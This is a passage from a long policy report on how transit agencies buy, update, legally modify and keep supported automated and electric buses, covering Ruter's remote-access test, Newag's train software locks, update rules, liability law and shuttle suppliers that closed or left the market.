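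Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics. The connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus had no such function. According to ScandAsia, changing its software requires a physical connection.

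Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and others use. The provider has since fixed them. Such weaknesses matter even to an agency that trusts its supplier, because an outsider might exploit them to send commands through the supplier's connection.

The test did not show that Yutong had ever misused its access. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* notes that Ruter reported no shutdown. Ruter's warning was about stopping a bus, not steering it. The bus's cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not transmit pictures.

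The test is also weak evidence of a difference between Chinese and European buses. Ruter tested one vehicle of each make, and the European one was three years older. A new European bus with wireless updates might have given the same result as the Chinese one.

Yutong disputes the conclusion. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that remote control is technically impossible and that it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval. It says these updates affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the vehicle's control systems. Ruter's finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that remote control is impossible, since a connection that reaches the power supply could carry a harmful command even if Yutong never sends one. Requiring the operator's approval is a good safeguard if the bus itself blocks unapproved updates,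 but if approval is only a step in Yutong's procedure, the operator has to trust Yutong to follow it.

#### What Ruter and others did next

Ruter decided to set stricter security requirements for future purchases and to develop firewalls that keep control of the buses local. It also began introducing a delay on signals to the bus, so that Ruter could inspect updates before they arrived. This was possible because the Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world. Ruter compares today's buses to a car from 2016 and expects later ones, with more driver support and automation, to be harder to secure. An automated bus may need outside connections for satellite positioning corrections, dispatch and remote supervision, so a firewall would have to let much more through.

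It is uncertain how much Ruter will learn from the delayed updates. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) write in *ITS Norway mener* that manufacturers control and encrypt the update process and protect it with intellectual property rights, so outsiders have no open access to it. Tjomsland works on Lion Cage, a Norwegian project on the security of connected vehicles. But a delay gives Ruter time to ask questions and try the new version on one bus, even if it cannot read the update.

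Some people in the Norwegian debate suggested simply taking out the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland reply that Ruter's test never demonstrated this. The testers only proposed isolating the communication module that contains the card. A modern vehicle can also receive signals by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite, and a SIM function can be built into a chip where nobody sees it.

The Norwegian government has since asked for better evidence. In *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), the transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) orders the roads administration to study, among other things, whether buses can run over time without a network connection. The results are due by 1 February 2027.

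In August 2026 the ministry also proposed guidance for counties that buy bus services. Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) recommends that they use several manufacturers and get a substantial share of their buses from countries that cooperate with Norway on security. The ministry acknowledges that remote access is a weakness of modern buses generally, and it thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to attack their own country's vehicle brands. Its main concern is concentration. The roads administration expects that, without new measures, about 60 percent of Norwegian buses will come from countries without such cooperation by 2033, and trouble at one supplier could then halt much of the fleet. Buying from several suppliers limits that damage even if nobody finds the flaw in the software. This is realistic for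 ordinary buses, but an agency with four automated shuttles can hardly buy them from three ADS suppliers.

Denmark's largest transit agency, Movia, said in September 2026 that it had found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. The consultancy EY had assessed Movia's bus manufacturers through questionnaires and written evidence, but EconoTimes notes that it did not test any buses. The assessment can therefore show that a manufacturer has a proper update procedure, but not what someone who ignored that procedure could do through the manufacturer's connection to the buses. Movia plans to seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and the reporting of security incidents. It had earlier estimated that choosing European-made buses would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year.

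Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a government letter, reports that Yutong's roughly 600 buses in England get their software updates in workshops, not remotely. A buyer can apparently have a modern electric bus without wireless updates.

### The locked trains in Poland

A firewall would not protect against a lock that is already in the software when the vehicle is delivered. Independent analysts reported such locks in trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag.

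In 2022 several Newag trains of Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland, would not start after an independent workshop called SPS had serviced them. SPS could find no mechanical fault and hired three specialists from Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, who got the trains running again. In December 2023 the specialists reported at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg, that the control software contained conditions under which a working train would refuse to move. Some of these conditions could arise when another company did the maintenance, such as a long stay at a competitor's workshop or the replacement of a part.

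Newag denied putting any such locks into its software. It called the accusations a smear by competitors and suggested that someone else had tampered with the trains. It then sued SPS and the three analysts for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the first hearing took place in Warsaw in August 2024. Polish prosecutors also opened an investigation. At the end of 2024 the lawsuit was still ongoing, and no court had established who wrote the disputed code.

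The analysts worked for a competitor of Newag's maintenance business, which is a reason for caution. But they explained their findings in public, where other specialists could challenge them. They also reported similar code in trains belonging to several other operators, which tampering in a single workshop would not easily explain.

Whoever was responsible, the railway owned trains it could not use, and its staff could not tell why. An agency buying automated buses could require the supplier to list every condition that prevents a bus from starting, and to warrant that there are no others. The list would also help mechanics tell a deliberate safety interlock from a defect. The agency would need someone to review the code to check the list.

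### The danger of waiting

Agencies also have good reason to want suppliers to be able to change the software quickly. Breivik and Tjomsland, who are otherwise critical of manufacturers' control, see a great advantage in wireless updates that correct faults without taking vehicles out of service. If an ADS supplier discovers that its buses are slow to detect cyclists in the rain, the buses will keep running with that fault while the agency tests the repair.

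A rough calculation can help decide whether to wait. Suppose the known fault causes f dangerous events per bus per day, and testing takes d days. The delay then costs fd events per bus. On the other side, let p be the chance that the update brings a new fault, q the chance that the test catches it, n the number of dangerous events it would cause per bus per day, and t the number of days it would otherwise go unnoticed. Waiting is worthwhile if

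pqnt > fd.

If a known fault causes one dangerous event per 10,000 bus-days, delaying the update by a week to test it leads to an average of 0.0007 events per bus. The update might have a 2 percent chance of introducing a new fault that causes one event per 1,000 bus-days and would otherwise last 30 days. If the test catches half of such faults, it prevents an average of 0.0003 events per bus, so the week's delay does more than twice as much harm as it prevents. Waiting would be better if an equally effective test took two days, or if the known fault were ten times rarer.

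These figures are invented, and an agency will rarely have reliable ones. But it can ask the supplier how often the known fault occurs, and prepare its tests in advance to keep d short. It can also avoid most of the risk by changing the service while it tests. For example, if the buses have trouble with cyclists in the rain, human drivers can take over on wet days, or the buses can stay in the depot.

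### An update procedure that allows for both risks

An agency and its supplier could agree on different rules for different kinds of update. The periods below are examples for a fleet of six buses.

| | Routine change | Safety repair | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Smoother docking at platforms | Late detection of cyclists in rain | Buses may fail to brake |
| Notice to the agency | 30 days | As soon as the supplier confirms the fault | Immediately, by telephone |
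| Service in the meantime | Continues | No automated driving in rain | Buses pull over at the next safe place |
| Test before installation | One week on a test bus, then two weeks on one bus in service | Two days on a test bus | A few hours on a test bus |
| Who decides | The agency | The agency, by a fixed deadline | The supplier may stop automated driving; the agency decides when it resumes |

The supplier's notice of an update should describe what changed and why, which buses the update affects, what tests the supplier ran and which parts of the safety case need revision. A general description such as "bug fixes and improvements" would not be enough. The supplier should also state whether the update changes any neural network's weights, since a retrained network can behave differently in situations unrelated to the repair.

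The test bus runs the route without passengers and then repeats a fixed set of scenarios, so that the agency can compare the results with the old version's. This finds frequent faults quickly. If a new version brakes for no reason once every 100 miles on average, the chance that a test bus completes 500 miles without showing the fault is e^(−5), or less than 1 percent. For a fault that occurs once every 1,000 miles, the chance is 61 percent. Because the test can miss rarer faults, a routine update should go next to one bus in service, with an attendant, and then to the other five.

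In an emergency, the supplier should be free to restrict the buses without anyone's consent. But driving more cautiously does not always make a bus safer, as when the tram hit the braking bus in Gothenburg. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on which restrictions are permitted, such as a lower top speed or pulling over at the next stop, and test them on the route. The emergency rule should not allow the supplier to extend what the buses do, for instance by raising their speed.

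The agency needs someone on call whenever buses are running, and the contract has to specify what happens if nobody responds to a proposed update by the deadline. Treating silence as consent would let updates through unexamined, but treating it as refusal could leave a dangerous fault in service. For safety repairs, it is safer for the affected buses to stop driving themselves until the agency decides.

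To return to an earlier software version, the bus must have kept the old program with its weights, maps and settings, and the supplier's servers must still work with it. Many vehicles are also designed to block older versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known weakness. The supplier therefore has to sign a special permission for the return. The agency should rehearse the procedure once before it accepts the buses. If the old version contains the dangerous fault that the update was meant to repair, the agency should restore it only with a restriction that avoids the fault, such as no automated driving in the rain.

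Suppliers will object, with some justification, that they cannot maintain a different version for every city. Each old version needs its own security repairs and tests, which take engineers' time away from improving the current one. A reasonable compromise is to let the agency postpone a routine update for up to six months, after which the supplier may stop supporting the old version. The agency should also record its reasons whenever it refuses or delays a repair, because after a crash investigators will ask why a bus was still running software with a known fault.

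## Who may lawfully change the software, and who answers for the vehicle afterwards?

A US transit agency that owns its automated buses can often change their driving software without asking a federal regulator, as long as its software licence allows it. In the European Union, an agency generally has to go through the manufacturer, which holds the approval for the automated driving system. Britain is setting up a system in which one authorised company is responsible for how a vehicle drives. In all three places, an agency that changes the software on its own takes on part of the responsibility for how the bus drives afterwards.

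Suppose an agency's buses wait at pedestrian crossings until the whole crossing is empty, and the agency wants them to move off once the pedestrian has left the bus's half of the road. On a street 7 metres wide, a person walking at 5 km/h needs about 2.5 seconds to cross the other half, so a bus that stops for pedestrians 20 times on a trip would save up to 50 seconds. The danger is that a pedestrian turns back, for example to pick up a dropped glove. Traffic law also has to allow the change. Many US states require drivers to yield only while the pedestrian is on the driver's half of the road or close to it, but other places are stricter.

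### United States: nobody has to approve the change

US federal law mainly regulates the sale of new vehicles. Manufacturers self-certify their vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve the designs first. The federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none specifies how an ADS should yield to a pedestrian.

A company that alters a certified vehicle before its first sale must certify the altered vehicle and add its own label. Once the agency has taken delivery, neither the agency nor a firm it hires has to certify the bus again. The Federal Transit Administration requires bus testing only for new bus models, and states that a grantee that rebuilds or modifies vehicles in its existing fleet does not need it. If the agency used federal money to buy a retrofit kit, the Buy America rules would apply to the kit unless the purchase was $150,000 or less.

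One federal rule restricts later changes by barring manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a federal safety standard requires. The rule does not cover vehicle owners, so an agency's own technicians may make changes that a hired workshop may not. Shortening the wait at the crossing would not disable any required equipment. But if the new program also interfered with the antilock brakes, which large buses must have, a firm that knowingly installed it would be breaking the law.

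Shuttles without a steering wheel or pedals need more care because they may be operating under a federal exemption, either the general one that manufacturers can seek or a separate one for research and demonstrations. NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, so a transit agency should ask to see them before changing the software.

#### Recalls

If a manufacturer or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA treats software as vehicle equipment for this purpose. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its driving software because its robotaxis had passed stopped school buses.

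A dangerous yielding rule in the supplier's software could lead to a recall of every bus that uses it. An agency that changed the rule on its own six buses would probably have no recall duty, because it neither made nor sold the buses. A firm that sold the same modification to several agencies probably would have one, because it would count as a manufacturer of vehicle equipment. An agency that modifies the software also has to plan for the supplier's recalls, because a recall update might overwrite the local change or fail to install on the modified program.

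#### The gap this leaves

The agency has no general federal duty to report the change at the crossing, so failing to report it carries no federal penalty in itself. A state permit may require a report, and a large agency must assess the change under its own safety plan. NHTSA also orders ADS developers and operators to report certain crashes, but those reports come after the harm has happened.

JTA complained that no federal process exists for approving ADS software. Its complaint concerned new vehicles, but an agency that modifies its software has the same problem, since there is no federal office it can ask to check its new yielding rule. JTA also suggested that federal rules should treat the driving technology separately from the vehicle, so that an agency could upgrade one without replacing the other. The common tests JTA asked for would let an agency that modifies its own software show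 that the altered bus had passed the same tests as the original.

### European Union: the manufacturer holds the approval

Under type approval, a public authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU rules for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer submits a description of the automated driving system (ADS) and an argument that it is safe. The authority then inspects the evidence, audits the manufacturer's safety management, and has the vehicle tested on a track and in real traffic.

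Unlike the US standards, these rules cover behaviour at a crossing. An ADS travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the ADS must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For pedestrians who may step into the road, the rules are based on a bus with standing passengers being able to brake at 6 m/s², compared with 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in. From 30 km/h, the bus would stop in about 6 metres at the higher rate and about 14 metres at the lower one. The harder braking protects pedestrians but increases the risk of falls on board.

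The rules also put numbers on yielding to other vehicles. When a bus turns across traffic that has priority, they assume that the other driver takes ρ = 1.5 seconds to react and should not have to brake harder than β = 3 m/s². A vehicle at speed v needs a distance of vρ + v²/(2β) to stop. Dividing by v gives the smallest acceptable gap in seconds:

t = ρ + v / (2β).

For a car approaching at 50 km/h, the gap is 3.8 seconds. If an agency wanted its buses to turn into gaps of 3 seconds to keep to the timetable, the manufacturer would have to depart from the standard values. The manufacturer may do so if it documents its assumptions, shows that they create no unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in service. The regulation has no similar procedure for an agency.

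#### When a setting counts as an update

A separate UN regulation, No. 156, covers software updates, and the EU applies it to buses. The UN (2021) defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters". A new rule for waiting at crossings can therefore count as an update even if nobody rewrites the program. Adjusting a setting is easier to defend as normal use if the approved design already lets the operator change it within limits the manufacturer has tested.

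Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), only the vehicle manufacturer or its representative can apply for approval. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update procedures, valid for up to three years. For each update, it must record the purpose, the systems that may be affected, whether any of them are type-approved, whether it sought approval for the update, and that the update passed its tests. It must also determine whether the earlier test results still cover the changed vehicle. If the new waiting rule could affect how reliably the bus avoids pedestrians, the manufacturer would probably have to go back to the approval authority.

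According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the British approval authority VCA, the EU rules on software updates apply where the manufacturer's updates affect approved characteristics. They have covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and newly built complete vehicles since July 2026. An agency that runs older buses may therefore have a fleet in which only some vehicles come under the rules.

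The regulation gives owners and fleet managers a right to information about updates. Before an update is installed, the manufacturer must be able to tell them what it is for and what it changes, and afterwards whether it succeeded. An agency that also wants a right to refuse updates needs it in the contract.

#### If the agency makes the change anyway

An approved bus no longer matches its approval if its software follows an unapproved rule for yielding. National law determines the consequences. In Germany, for instance, a vehicle loses its permission to operate if a change to it is likely to endanger other road users. The owner then needs an expert's report and a new permission before the vehicle can return to the road.

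The change would be hard to hide, because an approved ADS must record which software version is running whenever it starts emergency braking or detects a collision. Where the vehicle's design allows it, the ADS must also let inspectors check the software's integrity at periodic roadworthiness tests.

The manufacturer remains responsible for the safety of the automated driving system throughout the system's life, even after the approval authority has accepted the remaining risk, so it has good reason to refuse changes it does not control. It must give the owner and the transport operator a manual that describes the system, its restrictions and the necessary maintenance. The manufacturer keeps the confidential part of the safety analysis but must let the approval authority inspect it, which gives the authority access to evidence that the transit agency buying the buses cannot see.

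The manufacturer may also refuse because a change for one city is expensive. Fully automated vehicles come under an EU scheme for small production runs. UITP describes the limit as 1,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, but the European Commission text reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, counts registrations of each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment lifted the limit for automated valet parking, a change that does not help buses. A bus manufacturer therefore has few vehicles over which to spread the cost of documenting and testing a special rule for one city.

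### The new UN regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum voted for common rules on automated driving systems, and CTV News reported that officials expected them to take effect in January 2027. The rules, Regulation No. 185, were still legally a draft in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the regulation on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote by those taking part.

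The regulation covers buses as well as cars (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). That could make local changes easier to approve, because a manufacturer could use the layout of a particular crossing to justify a change. But the justification has to fit into the manufacturer's safety case, so the agency would still need the manufacturer's cooperation.

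The new rules do not give American agencies an approval process. The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. It voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, NHTSA had asked the public how the US position on these rules could relate to future domestic action, so any new requirement depends on a later American decision.

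### Great Britain: an authorised entity

In addition to type approval, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The benchmark for safety is a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, the journey also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. For an automated bus, the ADS supplier might be the authorised entity and a bus company the operator.

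Under this system, the authorised entity would have to ensure that the bus still met the conditions of its authorisation after the change to its yielding rule at the crossing. Those conditions may require the entity to notify the government or get approval first. The regulator can order corrections, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a criminal offence, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. If a bus operator changed the yielding rule secretly, the authorised entity would have to answer for behaviour it had not chosen, so its contract will almost certainly forbid this.

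The Act allows organisations other than manufacturers to become authorised entities. A candidate must be of good repute, have sound finances and be capable of meeting its obligations. A large transit agency could probably meet the first two requirements, but would find it hard to show that it could manage the safety of an ADS it had not written.

Much of this system was not yet working in late 2026. A permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May, but Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that London's first robotaxi service did not use it. The cars, which Wayve runs with Uber, have ordinary private hire licences and so must have a human driver. The safety principles that will guide authorisation were still a draft in September, when ITS UK, the transport technology association, answered the government's consultation (*Response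 to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The government has been aiming to implement the system fully in the second half of 2027. Until then, an agency that wants to change a trial bus has to work under the older vehicle rules and its agreement with the supplier.

Some public authorities also have influence through the permit scheme, because services that resemble taxis or franchised buses need local consent. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses possible criteria for consent, including road danger, congestion and accessibility. Before it consents, an authority could ask for notice of important software changes.

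### Software locks and copyright

Even if vehicle law allows a change, copyright law may prevent it. In the United States it is generally illegal to bypass a digital lock that protects a copyrighted program. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. One granted in October 2024 covers the software that controls a lawfully acquired vehicle, including a commercial one, if bypassing the lock is necessary to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a vehicle function.

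Yielding at a crossing is a vehicle function, so an agency that owns its buses would have a good argument that the exemption covers changing it. But the exemption excludes programs accessed through a separate subscription, which could include some remote supervision software. The exemption is also no defence against safety law or a claim for breach of contract. The law still bans the sale of tools for bypassing locks, so a specialist firm may hesitate to offer to bypass them for an agency. The supplier does not have to hand over source code or signing keys, and without them the right to change the software may have little practical value.

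European copyright law has a narrower but more secure right to correct errors. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between the software company Top System and the Belgian state, whose recruitment office had reconstructed the code of a program it used so that it could switch off a faulty function. The court held that a lawful purchaser may do this to correct errors that affect the program's operation. A contract may regulate how the purchaser does it but may not prohibit it entirely.

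A bus that fails to stop for pedestrians clearly has a software error in this sense, but one that waits 2.5 seconds longer than the agency would like is probably working as intended. Even if there is an error, the copyright ruling would not exempt the agency from the type-approval rules.

### What the EU Data Act adds

The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives customers access to data from connected products. It does not give an agency the right to alter an ADS, but the data could help the agency find out whether a change is necessary. The user of a connected vehicle, usually its owner or lessee, can obtain the data that its use generates and that the data holder can readily retrieve. The user pays nothing and can have the data sent to another company, such as a repair firm. Vehicles that enter the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to make such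 data accessible.

For the crossing, an agency could ask for speeds, braking commands and stopping times. The Act excludes information that a company derives from the data with complex proprietary algorithms, so an ADS supplier might refuse to provide the list of pedestrians its neural network detected, which is the most useful record for judging a yielding rule. The supplier can also demand safeguards for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share those secrets. The right belongs to the user, so a contractor that owns the buses has it directly, while the agency may need a contract clause that passes the data on.

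### Chinese and Russian software

An American agency also has to consider the nationality of whoever changes the software. Commerce Department rules prohibit the sale of new connected vehicles from model year 2027 onward if a company with specified ties to China or Russia supplied their automated driving software. The rules apply to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, so they cover the Toyota vans that May Mobility uses in Arlington but not a 40-foot bus. The department left trucks and buses to a separate rule.

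Software from before 17 March 2026 is exempt unless a company with such ties maintains or alters it after that date. An ADS supplier that hired a Chinese-owned engineering firm to correct the yielding rule could lose the exemption for vehicles it sold afterwards. The restrictions apply to manufacturers and importers, but they could still leave an agency's supplier unable to deliver more vehicles with the same software. A separate law generally prevents agencies from spending federal transit money on larger buses from Chinese-owned manufacturers.

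### Who pays after a crash?

Suppose the agency makes its change and, a month later, a pedestrian crosses the bus's half of the road, then turns back for a dropped glove. The bus has already started to move and hits him. He could sue the agency for making an unsafe change, the supplier for a defective product, or both.

Product liability rules in the United States vary by state, but a seller is generally responsible for a product that was defective when it left the seller's hands, and can defend itself by showing that someone later altered the product substantially. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice, a 1980 New York case, an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its production process. A worker put his hand through the hole and was injured. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, because the machine had been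 safe before the employer altered it. A transit agency that shortened a safety wait in a bus's software to keep to its timetable would be in a similar position to the employer.

However, a modification does not always release the manufacturer from liability. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), the same court held that the maker of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn users about the danger of removing its guard. A supplier that knows agencies alter its yielding rules should therefore warn them about the consequences. The injured pedestrian also has a practical reason to sue the supplier, since many states limit the damages a public body must pay.

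In the EU, new product liability rules apply to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective update or for failing to provide a necessary one. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, can become liable as its manufacturer. If no product safety law defines "substantial", the test includes whether the change creates a new hazard or increases the risk in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. A software change that lets a bus move off while someone is still on the crossing could easily meet that test. Courts may have to decide whether an agency that only modifies a bus it already runs has "put it into service".

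In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay first when an authorised automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. It may also claim the money back from the insured agency if the agency altered the software in a way the policy prohibited, or failed to install an update that it knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. These provisions will apply to automated buses once the government starts to authorise them.

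In each system, much depends on what caused the collision:

| What happened | The supplier's position | The agency's position |
|---|---|---|
| The bus moved off under the agency's new rule and the pedestrian turned back | Can argue that the agency's change caused the injury | Has to justify the change and how it tested it |
| The camera network missed the pedestrian, and the old rule would have failed too | Has difficulty blaming the change | Has a good defence if it can prove that the change made no difference |
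| The supplier made the change at the agency's request | Answers for the software it released | May share the blame if it withheld facts about the crossing |
| The agency postponed the supplier's repair of a known fault | Can show that it offered a remedy | Has to justify the delay |

Someone has to replay the recordings with both the old rule and the new one to tell the first two cases apart. The agency should therefore keep the original software version, the recordings and its test results. Without them, it may be unable to prove that its change did not contribute to a crash, even if that is true.

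The contract can require either the supplier or the agency to reimburse the other for damages, but an injured pedestrian keeps the right to sue either one. The Federal Transit Administration does not regulate product liability and leaves agencies to assess their exposure with insurers and state regulators. An agency should consult them before it changes the software, because an insurer may charge more or refuse to cover the modified buses.

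### Should only the maker change safety software?

Suppliers can make a good case for keeping control of changes. Changing a rule that looks local may affect other parts of the program. For example, the condition that ends a wait at a crossing might also control when the bus leaves a stop, so changing it could let the bus pull out while a passenger is walking in front of it. The supplier knows about such connections, has the full set of tests, and learns from incidents in other cities. Responsibility is also clearer when one company makes all the changes.

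Supporters of a right to repair reply that the supplier's control also protects its business. The supplier can refuse a useful change, charge a high price for it, or leave the market. The Polish railway's trains would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them, which shows how helpless an owner can be, whoever wrote the disputed code. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress that it had found little evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions. However, the commission looked mainly at consumer products and cars, and a bad repair to an automated bus could injure pedestrians, a danger that does not arise with products such as phones.

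A dispute in Massachusetts shows that a regulator can sometimes address a legitimate security concern without leaving repairs to the manufacturers. Voters approved a law in 2020 that gave car owners and independent workshops wireless access to vehicle data. In June 2023 NHTSA told manufacturers not to comply, because an attacker might use such access to control steering or brakes remotely. Two months later it accepted that manufacturers could offer access over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, which works only near the vehicle.

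The suppliers' argument is most convincing for an ADS's neural networks and emergency braking, because few agencies could test a change to them properly. It is weak for diagnosis and data, since inspecting a fault does not alter how the bus drives. For changes in between, such as how long the bus waits at a crossing, the quality of the testing matters more than which company makes the change. An independent firm could make such a change safely if it had the supplier's tests and documents and took legal responsibility for the result. US law generally allows such a firm to do the work and does not require those tests, while EU law makes it very hard for anyone except the manufacturer to get a change approved.

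An agency can avoid part of this problem when it buys the buses. It can ask the supplier to test several waiting rules for each type of crossing and include them in the safety case and, in Europe, in the type approval. The agency could then switch between these rules as traffic changes, and the supplier would remain responsible for each of them. The supplier will charge for the extra tests, but they will probably cost less than a new approval for a single crossing.

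## What happens when a supplier fails or leaves, and can another's software take over?

Since 2022, four companies that supplied automated shuttles for public services have closed, become insolvent or left passenger transport. In California, a service used another company's software to run a type of shuttle whose manufacturer had closed, but the service started two and a half years after the closure. What an agency can salvage depends largely on whether the supplier shuts down, finds a buyer or turns to other customers.

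### Local Motors closes

The American manufacturer Local Motors, whose main product was an electric shuttle with a 3D-printed body called Olli, shut down on 14 January 2022. Employees broke the news on LinkedIn, as The Drive reported, and the company had issued no formal statement that day, according to insauga's *Manufacturer of Whitby’s autonomous bus, Local Motors, shuts down* (2022).

The company that wrote Olli's driving software survived. Metro Magazine reports that the Olli 2.0 used an automation kit from Robotic Research, which is now called Forterra and supplies the ADS for Connecticut's buses. But with Local Motors gone, agencies had no manufacturer to supply spare parts, repair the steering and brakes, or answer for design defects.

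The Santa Clara Valley Transportation Authority (VTA) in California was using an Olli shuttle to develop accessibility features for patients at the veterans' hospital in Palo Alto. Riggs and Pande (2021) describe a wheelchair ramp from the specialist firm BraunAbility, and Mass Transit's *Local Motors debuts new accessibility features in partnership with SCVTA* reports test runs with it in San Jose. FTA lists an $845,000 grant for the project and reports that work with the Olli paused in early 2022. In January 2024 VTA launched a five-month service with a shuttle from Navya's successor. Lessons about disabled passengers' needs would still apply to the new shuttle, but a ramp designed for the Olli's body may not fit it.

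Toronto ended its on-road shuttle trial two weeks after Local Motors closed. The city had contracted the company in 2020 for a shuttle between the West Rouge neighbourhood and a railway station, and had already tested the vehicle in traffic (City of Toronto, 2022). Engadget's *After 15 years, Local Motors will reportedly cease operations this Friday* reports that the pilot had been due to start in February. The closure may not have been the only reason for ending the trial, because an automated shuttle in nearby Whitby had crashed in December 2021 and critically injured a man.

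### Navya finds a buyer

Navya, a French company, had sold more than 200 shuttles in 25 countries by the end of 2021. Navya (2023) reported revenue of €10.1 million for 2022, 45 percent of it from services, and an average shuttle price of €194,000. A court in Lyon placed the company in receivership on 1 February 2023. According to Navya (2023), operations continued while the receiver collected takeover bids. Unlike Local Motors' customers, Navya's customers therefore did not lose their supplier overnight.

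In April the court ordered the sale of most of Navya's assets to a joint venture of the French vehicle maker Gaussin and the Japanese electronics company Macnica. The price was €1.4 million (Navya, 2023), about the cost of seven Navya shuttles. A few large customers could have raised that much to buy the software, but they would have struggled to pay the people who understood it. The joint venture kept 143 of 206 French employees. Assuming each cost €70,000 a year, the payroll would be about €10 million, roughly Navya's entire revenue for 2022.

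French law lets the court decide which contracts pass to the buyer in such a sale. If an agency's maintenance contract is not among them, the agency has only a claim against the insolvent company, and such claims are rarely worth much. The new company, GAMA, stayed in the shuttle business. Osborne (2023), in *Navya receives first customer order following joint takeover by Gaussin and Macnica*, reported an order that August, and VTA's shuttle came from GAMA.

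VTA had replaced a shuttle from a company that closed with one from GAMA, whose majority owner, Gaussin, also got into financial difficulty. According to Gaussin (2024), Macnica provided 85 percent of GAMA's funding in 2023 because of Gaussin's financial problems, and all of it in 2024. Gaussin was by then under court protection from its creditors, and in June 2024 a judge allowed it to sell its 51 percent share of GAMA to Macnica.

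GAMA had more than 130 employees when it was sold, including the driving software team. The encyclopedia article *Navya SAS* gives the company's present name as Navya Mobility. The software survived two changes of ownership, probably because many of its developers moved with it and Macnica was willing to fund them.

### Oxa and EasyMile turn to industry

Oxa was solvent when it left passenger transport. When it announced its partnership with Beep in 2023, Oxa spoke of the potential to drive "several thousand vehicles over the coming years". Just over two years later, JTA disclosed that Oxa was leaving.

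Tech.eu's *UK self-driving startup Oxa raises $103M to scale industrial deployments* reports that Oxa raised the money in 2026 to expand at ports, airports, warehouses and other industrial sites. Almost half came from the British government's National Wealth Fund. Oxa's founder, Paul Newman, called automated driving in passenger cars "super, super hard" and said that industrial customers' needs were much clearer. His remark is weak evidence that automated transit is technically out of reach, because a shuttle on a fixed loop has an easier task than a car that must drive anywhere.

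The announcement contained no commitment to transit customers. The money does make it more likely that Oxa's code and engineers who know it will still be around in a few years, so Beep or JTA could try to buy further support. But those engineers now have other work, and Oxa has little reason to move them back to support 14 vans.

EasyMile, which made the shuttles in Columbus, has made a similar move. Airside International's *EasyMile confirms strategic pivot to autonomous heavy-duty vehicles* reports that over about 18 months the company narrowed its business to vehicles that move goods and baggage. It now licenses its software at more than 30 airport and industrial sites. EasyMile said these customers were more ready to move beyond pilots, but it did not mention support for the passenger shuttles it had already sold. The Karlsruhe researchers depend less on EasyMile than most owners do because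 they run their own driving software on one of its shuttles, though they may still need parts from the company.

FTA had warned agencies about such losses. In late 2021, its researchers gathered evidence that several American pilots had already needed to repeat a procurement after losing an essential partner. FTA advises agencies to prepare for this and to consider asking partners for regular updates on their business goals. Such updates cost almost nothing, but a supplier may not admit that it is thinking of leaving until it has decided.

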